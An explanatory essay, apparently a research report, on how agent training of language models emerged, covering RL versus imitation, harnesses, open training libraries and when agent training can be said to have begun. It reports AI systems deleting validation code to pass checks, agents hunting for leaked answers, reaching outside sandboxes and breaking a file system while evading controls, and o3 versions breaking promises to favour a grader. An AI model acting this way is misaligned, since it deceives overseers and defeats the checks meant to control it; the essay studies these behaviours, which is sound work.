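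They fine-tuned the model on successful sessions from the full pipeline, then applied RL in the simplified one. Each kind of training helped only in the pipeline where it had taken place:

- In the full pipeline, the fine-tuned model repaired 12.3% of the test cases, close to the 15.1% of GPT-4.1, whose sessions made up part of its training data. Adding RL left the model only marginally better than the original Qwen.
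- In the simplified pipeline, the RL model repaired 24% of the test cases and the original model 17%. On a separate validation set the figures were 27% and 7%. The fine-tuned model was no better than the original.

The RL model learned mainly to rebuild the project and upgrade its dependencies, the outside packages that the project needs. These actions made up most of its tool calls after RL, and about 81% of the errors in the data involved dependencies. After three times as many training steps, its success rate reached 65%, but it achieved this by deleting the code that validated the result. Such a repair should have failed the coverage check in the full pipeline.

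The study is small, and the two pipelines differ in several ways, so we can't tell which difference hurt performance. It is still a reason for caution about the gains in the open experiments, because Golubev and colleagues and the DeepSWE developers tested their models in much the same set-up they had trained them in.

### Tasks or algorithms?

DeepSeek's newest model was much more robust to changes in its surroundings, which DeepSeek credits to the tasks it trained on. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes "essentially all" of the gains from post-training (all training after pretraining) to the scale, variety and checkability of its synthetic data and environments.

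DeepSeek is comparing better tasks with better algorithms here, so the statement isn't evidence against RL. It kept the established sequence of fine-tuning on examples, RL and distillation, and changed what went into it. The model still learned from those environments through RL, and its scores on coding benchmarks kept rising as DeepSeek added more RL steps.

DeepSeek's results allow only a rough comparison, because it does not publish a run of the new model on the old tasks. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash was about as good as the older and much larger V4-Pro, but afterwards it was far ahead on agent tasks.

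| | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, HumanEval | 76.8% | 79.4% |
| Base model, BigCodeBench | 59.2% | 60.6% |
| Finished model, DeepSWE benchmark | 62.7% | 74.2% |
| Finished model, Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 11.8% | 30.0% |

If the two base models were about equal and the training methods were the same, most of the difference must have come from the tasks and the amount of training on them. But the newer base model was better at predicting DeepSeek's own unpublished code and documents, so it may have had strengths that the public benchmarks missed. In CodeMidas, a model learned more from a smaller, filtered set of tasks, which is consistent with DeepSeek's account.

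Credit is hard to divide between RL and data. A model can learn to imitate a recorded session without RL, but it learns nothing from an environment with a test at the end until it attempts the task and the result is used to train it. With that kind of data, the improvement depends on both the task and RL, so it can't be neatly split between them.

### How much harness does a strong model need?

In 2024, the harness greatly affected how well both GPT-4 Turbo and weaker open models performed. If that were still true, much of the progress since then might be due to better harnesses.

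Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested this on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions in which an agent builds a predictive model and can win a medal by placing well against human entries. They kept the language model, hardware and time limit the same and added one feature at a time.

In the simplest setup, the model wrote a whole program in one reply, and the harness ran it and returned any error message. In the next, the model worked in a session where it could read and write files and run commands itself. This change dramatically improved the results of strong models, which was the largest effect in the study. Even the weaker Gemma 4 benefited.

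After that, more scaffolding brought no significant gains. Four ways of choosing which earlier solution to develop further produced results within 2.7 percentile points of each other, well within the margin of error. The agent won medals more often than with any of the four when it worked in a single uninterrupted session and decided for itself what to try next. Letting it delegate to subagents didn't help. Three agents working in parallel and sending each other messages had a medal rate of 33%, compared with 56% for one agent alone.

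They also ran four published harnesses built for this kind of work. With the model GLM 5.2, the plain session won medals in 62.5% of competitions, while the best of the four harnesses won medals in 47.1%. Gemma 4 was the only model with which one of the harnesses did better than the plain session, and the margins of error overlapped. Using the model cost about $12 a run in the plain session, compared with $2 in one of the harnesses. Almost all of the difference was because a single long session sends its whole history back to the model at every turn. Renting the hardware cost more than either.

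Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that training models as coding agents has replaced much of what harness designers used to supply by hand. This is an inference, because they did not vary the training, but it fits the history. Xia and colleagues built Agentless in 2024 because models got lost in long sessions, and later models had trained on long sessions. The conclusion also fits DeepSeek's tests, in which V4.1-Flash did best in two of the plainest harnesses. Its scores still varied with the harness, so harnesses still matter, but more for whether they give the model direct access to files and commands than for the planning they impose.

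Agents need a shell and a file system, but both existed long before 2021, so they can't explain the change alone. The base model and imitation explain much of what an agent can do, including most of Kimi-Dev's head start. RL most clearly improves how often a model succeeds on one attempt, and it helps most when the training tasks are varied and similar to the work the agent will eventually do.

### What RL teaches a model to aim for

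RL can also change what a model does when its instructions conflict with what it expects to be rewarded for. The reward is computed by a program or model called the grader. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as a model that does whatever the grader rewards. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues made two copies of the same model and gave them opposite beliefs (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

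They did this by fine-tuning each copy of the model on invented documents. One set might state that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while the other set states the reverse. Both copies then get the same task. If their behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's stated preference, the model is following the grader. The researchers did not put these preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

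The group, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in one RL run. The run included no safety training, so none of these versions is the o3 that OpenAI released. In one task, the model promises a supervisor that it will be honest, then finds that it can complete the job only by breaking that promise.

| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
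|---|---|---|
| Documents: the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents: the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other parties against each other, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little during the run, which suggests that the growth wasn't just due to later versions absorbing the documents better.

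This is better evidence about RL than most of the comparisons above, because the versions came from the same run and differed mainly in how much RL they had been through, but it is still a single run at one company. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, and did not find it. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it suggests that RL with verifiable rewards doesn't always have this effect.

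Why would such a trait spread when nobody rewards it? An equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, gives part of the answer:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

Here z is 1 for an attempt that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, w is the weight that training gives to the attempt, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, which is positive whenever attempts with the trait tend to receive more weight, for whatever reason. The second term covers changes in the trait itself from one generation to the next.

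Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the shopping-cart bug and two pass. In three of the eight, including both successes, its reasoning speculates about how the patch will be tested, so the trait's frequency is 0.375. If training keeps only the successes, w is 1 for those two and 0 for the rest, so w̄ is 0.25. The covariance is 2/8 − 0.25 × 0.375, or about 0.156, and dividing by w̄ gives 0.625. If the second term adds no change, the frequency rises from 0.375 to 1. GRPO would take a smaller step in the same direction. The arithmetic is the same whether the speculation helped the model or merely accompanied its successes.

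*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a model's features, which are patterns in its internal activity. The experiment trained the model on school mathematics with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The experimenters measured features at one layer and trained only the layers after it, which kept the second term at zero. Over 20 updates, the equation accurately accounted for the changes in the features.

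Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, want to do this for traits that matter to safety. Their framework, introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Trying to work out what the grader rewards is such a strategy, whereas upgrading a package only helps with a certain kind of error. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which the training has to be more varied for reward-seeking to take over if it is rarer at the start.

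If that is right, developers face a trade-off. LinkedIn's narrow training produced skills that didn't carry over to a slightly different pipeline, and DeepSeek's remedy was to train on many different tasks and harnesses. But that variety would also favour a model that looks for the grader in each of them. The model's starting point matters too. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a process in which RL amplifies tendencies that earlier training had already made common. Either a different starting point or less varied tasks might explain why Olmo 3 didn't behave like o3, but nobody has yet varied one while holding the other fixed.

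## What could people on the training teams see?

Most people on a training team would have seen some sign of agent training, but few jobs showed the whole process. Those who built tasks or ran sandboxes could tell that the model was taking actions and getting results back. A specialist in RL algorithms might have seen the same formula and graphs as before. In open RL libraries, switching from training on single answers to training on many turns can mean changing one number.

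### Five jobs

Companies divide this work differently, and people move between jobs, so the roles in this table are simplified.

| Role | Daily work | Signs of agent training | Why someone might miss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | collecting, filtering and mixing text and code | requests for recorded agent sessions or much longer documents | the model takes no actions at this stage |
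| Environment building | writing tasks, installing software, writing the checks | tasks with tools, where one action affects the next | the same task can serve to test a finished model |
| Sandbox operation | keeping containers running, setting limits on time and network access | thousands of sandboxes that stay open between commands | tests of finished models look much the same |
| RL algorithms | reading graphs, adjusting the loss, finding out why runs fail | a mask on tool output, several training samples from one attempt | the loss and most of the graphs stay the same |
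| Product | studying what users ask for, planning features | requests for training tasks that match a planned feature | a better harness could also explain a new ability |

Pretraining staff work furthest from the finished agent. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Casey Chu of OpenAI explains that a model has to manage basic tasks before RL on computer use can work. Chu's team had spent two or perhaps three years getting models to understand web pages well enough. People who did that work were preparing a model for agent training, but they may never have come across an episode or a reward. A request for recorded agent sessions, like those in Kimi-Dev's mid-training data, would have been a clearer sign of agent training, though it would have pointed to imitation rather than RL.

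Environment builders are much closer to it, because they decide what the model can do, what information it gets back and when the job is finished. The maintainers of OpenEnv, an open-source system for packaging environments, describe this work in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). In one example, a set of calendar tasks built by the company Turing, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when a task gave each calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% when it described the calendars in ordinary language. Anyone who looked into those failures would have read an agent's attempts to find things out for itself.

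Much of the job is the less interesting work of finding faults in the tasks and the scoring. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 59,136 bug-fixing tasks from a public collection. Of these, 18,033 had no description of the problem, and 1,265 were missing a version of the code. Faults in the scoring can be harder to spot. One OpenEnv maintainer was training a model to paint watercolours by writing code, and attempts got a reward of zero whenever the drawing program timed out or the scorer was unavailable. This trained the model as if those paintings were bad, until the maintainer excluded such attempts.

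Even a builder who knows a task thoroughly may not know what it will be used for. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts RL training, uses the same environment definition to train models, test them and generate synthetic data. An outside supplier could therefore deliver hundreds of tasks without learning whether the customer trained on them. People who write agent programs may not know how their code is used either, since rLLM, an open RL library, runs the same agent code for testing and training.

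Sandbox operators can learn a lot from requests alone. At DeepSeek, each request includes a lifetime for the sandbox, and the platform counts running sandboxes by user and by task. Huang and colleagues also report that processor use typically jumps while the sandbox sets up, briefly for each command, and often again for the final tests. Unlike a one-off check of a finished answer, this pattern has pauses between commands.

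This pattern shows that a model is acting, but not that anyone is training it. Evaluations produce the same pattern, and so do the agents that build DeepSeek's environments, although those agents have separate accounts. A better sign of training would be a request from the RL program to freeze every sandbox belonging to an interrupted training job.

### A change of one number

Suppose a team already trains a model to fix bugs in a single answer. With invented names, its settings might change like this:

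```python
# Before
train(tasks=bugs, reward=run_tests, max_turns=1)

# After
train(tasks=bugs, reward=run_tests, max_turns=50,
      tools=[run_command], sandbox_lifetime=3600)
```

With the new settings, the model can run commands in a sandbox for up to an hour and take up to 50 turns. The loss also needs a mask on the terminal's output, but the library may already have one. In verl, another open library, the loop returns a mask with every attempt, according to the guide *Agent Loop*. If the model answers once and uses no tools, every entry in the mask is 1, so it has no effect.

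At least two libraries define single-turn training as a special case of multi-turn training. In rLLM's *Base Environment*, `SingleTurnEnvironment` is a version of `MultiTurnEnvironment` with `max_turns` set to 1. The multi-turn class allows three turns if a programmer doesn't set a limit. In Verifiers, Prime Intellect's library, `SingleTurnEnv` is also a `MultiTurnEnv` with `max_turns=1`, but it belongs to an older design that Prime Intellect plans to remove. The newer design keeps tasks and harness separate, so a team might switch from single-turn to multi-turn training by naming a different harness in its settings.

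A third library, OpenRLHF, describes all its training in terms of agents. According to its *Design Paradigm*, every run, including ordinary RL from human feedback, goes through a component named `AgentExecutorBase`. By default the model gives one answer, which the developers estimate is enough for about 99% of uses. A single flag switches to many turns, and the loss is computed the same way in both cases.

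The word "agent" in a program is weak evidence of agent training. PSRL's *Agentic RL* uses the name `GenerateAgentLoop` for a loop with a single turn. Similarly, NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* uses "environment" for a program that marks answers to maths problems. The same guide explains which graphs to watch during training, such as entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are, and the gap between the probabilities computed when generating text and when training on it. These graphs help an engineer tell whether a run is healthy, but they look much the same whether the model is solving equations or operating a computer.

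An engineer who checks the settings can also be misled. In Verifiers, `max_turns=-1` means no limit, as Prime Intellect explains, so a search for values above 1 would miss the longest episodes. NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym Integration* covers a form of distillation in which the environment's settings determine the number of turns and the trainer's limit has no effect. Time limits can be just as easy to miss. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers multi-turn RL with a setting for how long an attempt may run before it counts as a failure. The default is 600 and the maximum is 86,400, the number of seconds in a day.

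A small change in one file can depend on a lot of work elsewhere. OpenRLHF's flag points to another file, where somebody has to write the code that starts an episode and responds to each action. Somebody else has to provide the sandboxes.

### Training inside someone else's harness

Early RL libraries generally required users to build the agent's loop into the training program. An engineer who wanted to train a model in an existing harness had to rewrite the harness first, and would have known exactly how the agent worked. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Lightning*, separated the two programs at Microsoft Research, so that the agent's code needed almost no changes. In the 2026 version, which has only about 3,500 lines of code, an attempt goes as follows:

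1. The trainer registers an attempt at a task, and a separate program starts the harness, usually on another group of machines.
2. The harness requests text from a model as it normally would, but its settings now give the address of a proxy, a program that passes messages on.
3. The proxy forwards each request to the model in training and records both the request and the response.
4. When the attempt is over, the trainer collects the record and the reward, and updates the model.

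The trainer thus gets a list of pairs, each made up of a prompt from the harness and the model's response. It has no direct record of the commands that ran in between, and their results appear only if the harness includes them in a later prompt. The harness's developers don't need to know that anyone is training a model with it. *Polar* (2026) uses the same approach and accepts requests in the formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it works even with harnesses whose source code is unavailable.

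OpenEnv lets different people build the environment and the trainer. The trainer calls `reset` to start an episode, `step` to submit an action and get the result, and `state` to check the current situation. These commands are the same for a word game and a calendar, so the trainer's developers can leave the details of each environment to whoever builds it. OpenEnv's *Coding Agent Training with TRL (Pi)* uses this interface with an unmodified coding agent, which keeps its own planning, tools and stopping rule while OpenEnv records what it does. Harbor, another framework, also separates the task from the sandbox, and Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains how to train with different combinations of the two.

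Once harnesses are interchangeable, a team can train one model in several of them, as DeepSeek did with V4.1-Flash. FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL* covers doing this with open models in harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. OpenAI and Anthropic train models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to use the companies' own harnesses, according to *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* from Hugging Face, which developed neither model.

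This separation gives RL specialists new problems, some of which are signs of agent training. A harness works with text, while the trainer needs the exact tokens that the model generated. Suppose the model writes "having" as the tokens `h` and `aving`. When the harness sends the conversation back for the next turn, the tokenizer may split the same word into `hav` and `ing`. The trainer can then no longer join the two turns into one sequence without changing what the model received, so it treats them as separate training samples. An attempt is also split when the harness summarises a session or starts a subagent. In a coding run by He and colleagues, only 36% of attempts stayed as a single sample, and the average attempt produced 2.4 samples.

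The extra samples can distort GRPO's comparison between attempts. Suppose one attempt succeeds and is split into three samples, while another fails and remains a single sample. If the trainer averages over attempts, the mean reward is 0.5, so the success is 0.5 above the mean and the failure is 0.5 below it. If the trainer averages over samples, the mean is 0.75, so the success is 0.25 above the mean and the failure is 0.75 below it, even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

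He and colleagues therefore average over attempts and give every attempt equal weight in the loss. With both changes, the model solved up to 38.2% of its validation tasks, compared with 35.0% with neither. Changing only the average lowered the score to 33.1%. They appear to have run each version once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. In a longer run with both changes, training on about 6,000 tasks raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%.

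An engineer who had to fix the averaging would know that the model was working inside a harness. Trouble with mismatched tokens is weaker evidence, because verl's developers once found that it kept even single-turn training from converging. The tutorial *Agentic RL Token-In, Token-Out Done Right* (2026), however, introduces the problem as one that appears when a team adds tool calls to a training loop that had been running smoothly, and the loss starts to spike.

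### What insiders have said

Open libraries show how a team could make the change, but not how OpenAI or Anthropic write their internal code. Outsiders learn about that mostly from what companies choose to publish and from staff who have permission to speak. These accounts probably leave out many failed projects and disagreements. How freely employees can describe those depends partly on legal protection for reporting.

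TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, from August 2025, relies partly on unnamed sources and describes the work of Hunter Lightman, who joined OpenAI in 2022, on MathGen, a team trying to make models better at mathematics. In 2023 OpenAI had a breakthrough by combining language models, RL and extra computing time for reasoning. Two sources told TechCrunch that OpenAI set up an "Agents" team shortly afterwards under Daniel Selsam, whose work became part of the project that produced o1. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI did not at first distinguish between reasoning models and agents, and wanted systems that could complete complex tasks.

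A team's name was therefore a poor guide to the kind of training it did. A member of the Agents team could have been helping to build o1-preview, which OpenAI had not trained to run code or edit files. Members of MathGen could have thought of their work as mathematics, although it contributed to the reasoning that later agents used. The name "Agents" does show that OpenAI had agents as a goal by 2023, before it had released a reasoning model.

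In an interview with Sequoia Capital, the ChatGPT agent team described a later project, in which they could hardly have doubted that they were training an agent. ChatGPT agent combined deep research with Operator, an earlier OpenAI product that browsed websites by clicking and typing. Edward Sun, a member of the team, said that OpenAI trained the new model with the same RL technique as o1. The team put a text browser, a visual browser, a terminal and other tools into one virtual machine and gave the model hard tasks without telling it which tool to use when. They rewarded it for completing the tasks correctly and efficiently.

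The algorithm would have been familiar to an RL specialist, but the machinery around it was new and much less stable. Sun recalled setting up hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at the same time, all visiting the internet, and said that training sometimes failed when websites went down or reached capacity. Earlier in the interview, Chu had estimated "thousands of VMs, maybe". The two may have been thinking of different stages, or close colleagues may have had different ideas of the scale. When the interviewer asked whether these were the longest tasks OpenAI had launched, Isa Fulford, who worked on deep research, did not know how long Codex could run.

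Product staff were involved from the beginning. A member of the Operator team studied what people were asking Operator to do and found many research tasks, such as planning a trip before booking it. Researchers, designers and product staff then decided what the new agent should be able to do and planned the training from there. Sun said applied engineers, who normally build the product, helped train the model, and some researchers helped deploy it. The research groups were small, with three or four people on deep research for most of its history and about six to eight on computer use.

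The computer-use part also had a revealing code name, "World of Bits 2". The original World of Bits was an OpenAI project from around 2017 that tried to use RL to train agents to operate websites with a mouse and keyboard. Anyone who knew about it would have recognised the new project as a second attempt. Chu thought it succeeded because of scale, and guessed that the amount of training had grown about 100,000-fold.

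### What the logs recorded

A log of a full session is the most direct evidence a team member could have, because it shows what the model did as well as how it scored. But there are too many sessions for people to read, so He and colleagues store the attempts and their container logs and have AI agents look through them for problems. In this way they found that their model had sometimes obtained a finished solution instead of working one out, so they limited what it could reach from the sandbox.

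DeepSeek had similar trouble on a larger scale. Huang and colleagues report that agents searched the platform's files and communication channels for leftover answers, and looked outside the sandbox for existing solutions. After DeepSeek tightened access, one agent tried to get around the new controls and damaged a file system so badly that it shut down. Agents also caused failures without trying to cheat. A routine search crashed the core of an operating system, and a command that never stopped printing filled tens of gigabytes of storage.

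The same incident could look different to people in different jobs. An undetected shortcut raises the reward, so it looks like progress on an RL specialist's graph. An environment builder might notice that a hard task had suddenly become easy. A sandbox operator might see only a broken machine and assume it was an ordinary fault. Huang and colleagues warn that checking the final result can't reliably show whether an agent solved a task as intended, so a person or another model has to review the session.

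Anyone who read the log of a session would see the model try something, get a response and try something else. They couldn't tell from the log alone whether the session was part of training, because DeepSeek tests its models on the same platform. To find out, they would also have to check whether the job that requested the sandbox later updated the model's parameters.

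## When could an engineer have said that agent training had begun?

An engineer who trained the first Codex in 2021 could not have said that agent training had begun, but one who worked on WebGPT's RL stage a few months later could have. Many kinds of training fall between these two cases, and it is unclear whether they count because people use the term "agent training" loosely. Eight events could plausibly mark the start, but choosing any one of them would misclassify some kinds of training.

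### Eight candidate points

Agent training ordinarily means training that makes a model better at choosing actions in a loop. A candidate's answer for a case is a mistake when it conflicts with that usage. This leaves some room for judgement, but most of the mistakes in the table are clear.

| Candidate point | Earliest case | Wrongly includes | Wrongly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program executes the model's output | Codex, 2021 | running Codex's programs just to test them | fine-tuning Qwen on other models' sessions |
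| Developers train the model to write tool calls | WebGPT, December 2021 | Toolformer, with one call per input | Universe's agents, which pressed keys |
| The reward depends on running the output | Le and colleagues' code model, 2022 | R1-Zero, with one answer per attempt | a browser agent whose judge is another model |
| The model acts again after seeing a result, within one rewarded episode | WebGPT's RL stage, December 2021 | RLEF, with up to three tries at a puzzle | Kimi-Dev's agent, which imitated Claude |
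| The model decides when to stop | WebGPT, December 2021 | a chat model that ends its own reply | attempts that run into a turn limit |
| Tasks are meant to run unattended for hours | OpenAI's Codex, February 2026 | factory robots | bug fixes that take ten minutes |
| Goal-seeking that nobody specified appears | WebGPT, December 2021 (weak evidence) | a recommender that changes its users' tastes | any run that goes as planned |
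| The company calls the product an agent | Salesforce and Microsoft, 2024 | a relabelled chatbot | WebGPT |

Engineers may run a model's output only to grade it. The first Codex, for example, was never rewarded when its code passed the tests. By contrast, Pan and colleagues could train Qwen on agent sessions without running anything Qwen wrote, because GPT-4o and Claude had already produced those sessions.

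Tool calls are a better sign that agent training had begun. Toolformer is a difficult case because it learned to write calls but not to use the result of one call in choosing the next. Researchers trained agents without tool calls on OpenAI's Universe platform, but those agents weren't language models. It is hard to find a language model that was trained as an agent without tool calls.

The source of the reward is a poor guide to whether training counts as agent training. *OpenWebRL* (2026) uses multi-turn RL to train a model to operate a browser with 13 actions, such as dragging an object or opening a tab. A program checks only that the model's commands have the right format. Another model then judges the attempt from the instructions, the final answer, three recent screenshots and a list of what the agent did. This should still count as agent training, even though the judge isn't a test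 suite.

The closest to a good criterion is whether the model acts again after seeing the result of an action. Among the GPT models, this points to WebGPT, but the WebGPT paper by Nakano and colleagues lists earlier work with other kinds of models. In 2019, for example, Yuan and colleagues used RL on reading-comprehension tasks in which the system searched and scrolled through a document.

WebGPT had two commands for stopping. One led to the answer, and the other marked the question as nonsense or controversial and skipped the answer. During RL, Nakano and colleagues also limited each episode to a random number of actions between 20 and 100. An episode could therefore end by the model's choice or at the limit, and it makes little sense to count only the first kind as agent training. Training can still reward a model for knowing when to stop. In *OpenWebRL*, an attempt that runs out of steps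 scores zero however well it was going, so the model has to issue its `done` command in time.

Long unattended runs are a late and unreliable sign that agent training had begun. The clearest early case is Lopopolo's account of Codex working for more than six hours at a time, although OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months earlier to continue past its context limit. Faster chips would shorten a run without changing what the model had learned. Machines that aren't agents also run for a long time. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) call factory robots autonomous but not agents, because the robots act only inside the factory and affect only the product. That reason can't be quite right, since a coding agent in a sandbox is confined too. A better reason is that engineers usually specify a factory robot's movements in advance,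 whereas a coding agent chooses which files to open.

Goals that nobody specified are more worrying, but they are not unique to agents. Chan and colleagues point out that even a simple predictive algorithm may shift its users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. WebGPT is a faint early example. Its training rewarded it for picking references that the labellers would find convincing, even if they did not reflect the evidence fairly. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in its tendency to accept whatever a question assumed, though that tendency could equally have come from GPT-3.

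Such goals are also hard to notice during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned a reward only for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was normally at the end of the level. When it was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Until then, its behaviour had fitted both collecting the coin and reaching the end, so an observer could not have told which goal it was learning.

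Product names are the weakest evidence of when agent training began, because a company can adopt the word "agent" without training anything. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists some of the announcements of 2024, including Microsoft's addition of "autonomous agent" features to its Copilot products and Salesforce's goal of deploying a billion agents by the end of 2025. WebGPT's developers, by contrast, trained an agent but described their work as question answering.

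### The argument that no such point exists

If every candidate fails, perhaps nothing ever marked the beginning. In 2023, the year OpenAI set up its "Agents" team, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from the same company, wrote that there was "no clear line" between agents and systems like GPT-4. A sceptic could turn this into an argument:

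1. Training a model to complete text is not agent training.
2. No single change to a training method turns it into agent training.
3. Therefore no number of such changes does, and nobody has ever trained an agent.

The argument has the same form as an ancient puzzle described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains aren't a heap either. The reasoning also works backwards. If a million grains are a heap and removing one never makes a difference, a single grain is a heap. Likewise, a sceptic could start from DeepSeek's training in thousands of sandboxes, remove one turn or one tool at a time, and conclude that predicting the next token of a Python file is agent training. Something must be wrong with the argument, because it supports opposite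 conclusions.

The second premise is more plausible than it looks. Raising the limit from 50 turns to 51 makes no difference, and even the step from imitation to RL can be small. REINFORCE weights each attempt by its reward minus a baseline. If the baseline is zero and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failed attempts drop out and every success has a weight of 1, just as when a model imitates its own successful attempts. The fine-tuning in Golubev and colleagues' warm-up therefore started in the same direction as an RL update without a baseline. About 9% of the warm-up attempts succeeded, so a baseline equal to the average reward, 0.09, would have given each success a weight of 0.91 and each failure a weight of −0.09. The larger difference came afterwards, since RL keeps drawing new attempts from the updated model while fine-tuning stays with the old ones.

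### Does a second turn make the difference?

One change in the series looks substantial. Once a model can take more than one action before it receives a reward, the formal problem has many steps instead of one, and the best behaviour can be different.

Suppose that half of the projects in a training set have the workaround in `invoice.py` and half don't, and the prompt shows only `cart.py`. The two kinds of project need different patches, and each patch fails in the other kind. If the model has only one step (T = 1), it can only guess which patch to write, for an average reward of 0.5. If it has two steps (T = 2), its best first action is to open `invoice.py`, because it can then write the right patch every time. With γ at 0.99, its average return is 0.99. Opening the file earns no reward in itself, so doing it when T = 1 would end the attempt with a reward of 0.

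This is the strongest objection to the second premise, and Butlin (2022) builds a theory of agency on much the same idea in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. On this view, an agent is something that has learned to produce outputs because of what they make possible later in an episode. A program that learns Atari games by RL qualifies, because a move that scores nothing may lead to a position where high scores are possible. Butlin excludes image classifiers, because the label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Butlin also excludes systems that solve bandit problems and language models trained only to predict the next word.

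That gives the engineer a definite test, which classifies Codex and WebGPT's RL stage as expected. InstructGPT is harder to classify. Ouyang and colleagues called its setting a bandit environment, which would rule it out. But Butlin says a language model could learn to choose words for the sake of later words if, in training, its outputs affected its next inputs and something evaluated the whole sequence. InstructGPT's training met both conditions, if each token counts as an action. The test therefore draws a clear line only if the engineer has already decided that the environment must be something other than the model's own text.

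Even with that settled, one reply to the objection is that a coding puzzle with two tries satisfies the test. RLEF's models got up to three tries and learned to use the test results. Butlin could accept this, since the theory is about the most minimal form of agency, but few people who ask whether a company has started training agents have a puzzle-solver in mind. Zhang and colleagues' formal distinction needs only a second step, but their definition of agentic RL in words adds planning, tool use, memory and self-reflection. Anyone who also requires those faces a series of small steps again, from three turns to four and so on up to a hundred.

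The second reply is that a model can become an agent without multi-turn RL, as Kimi-Dev did by imitating Claude's sessions. Butlin says of cases like this that the imitator is not an agent, even if it behaves exactly like one, because agency depends on how a system came to behave as it does. The usefulness of looking at code before patching it may have shaped Claude's sessions, but it shaped the imitator only through them. This position is consistent, but it does little to help someone predict what the imitator will do with a terminal.

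So a single change can alter the kind of problem the model is learning to solve, and the second premise is false if it denies this. But the premise may well be true if it means that no single change turns what people would clearly not call agent training into what they clearly would.

### Clear cases on both sides

The sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow even then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists of vagueness think the heap argument is defective, but they disagree about where it fails. Some hold that "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. Others, called supervaluationists, hold that there are many acceptable ways to draw the boundary. On their view, something is definitely a heap if it counts as one wherever we draw the boundary, definitely not a heap if it never does, and a borderline case otherwise.

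The supervaluationist method suits agent training well. Three of the eight candidates are reasonable ways to draw the line, as long as "stopping" means ending a whole session and not just a reply.

| Training | Learns tool calls | Acts again before the reward | Learns to end the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, next-token training | no | no | no |
| R1-Zero | no | no | no |
| Toolformer | yes | no | no |
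| RLEF | no | yes | no |
| Kimi-Dev, imitation of agent sessions | yes | no | yes |
| WebGPT's RL stage | yes | yes | yes |
| Golubev and colleagues' RL | yes | yes | yes |

Codex and R1-Zero clearly weren't given agent training, while WebGPT's RL stage and Golubev and colleagues' RL clearly were agent training. The three cases in the middle are borderline. A reader could dispute a cell or two, for instance by counting each program that RLEF's model submitted as a tool call, but that wouldn't change how the four clear cases are classified.

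The method also explains how agent training can have begun without having one correct start date. If learning tool calls is enough, Meta's agent training had begun by early 2023, with Toolformer. If the model must act again before receiving its reward, the table's earliest date for Meta is October 2024, with RLEF. Training began on either definition, but the dates differ. The definitions agree for OpenAI because WebGPT meets all three. In 2021, an engineer on WebGPT could have said without qualification that the project was training an agent, while a colleague working on InstructGPT at nearly the same time could have said that theirs was not. Agent training had reached OpenAI's products by February 2025 at the latest, when deep research came out.

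Engineers rarely get to compare the two ends like this. They see the changes in order, as in a version of the puzzle called the forced march, where a speaker has to say for each pile in turn whether it is a heap. Each pile looks like the last, so the speaker never has a good moment to change the answer. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on a similar trap, the unwelcome task that can always wait until tomorrow. A team that plans to discuss agent training once it starts could keep putting off the discussion in the same way. But an engineer can also say "I'm not sure" for a while, and can be unsure about RLEF while still being sure about WebGPT.

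### The run and the model

Whether a training run is agent training is a different question from whether the resulting model will act as an agent, though the two are easy to confuse.

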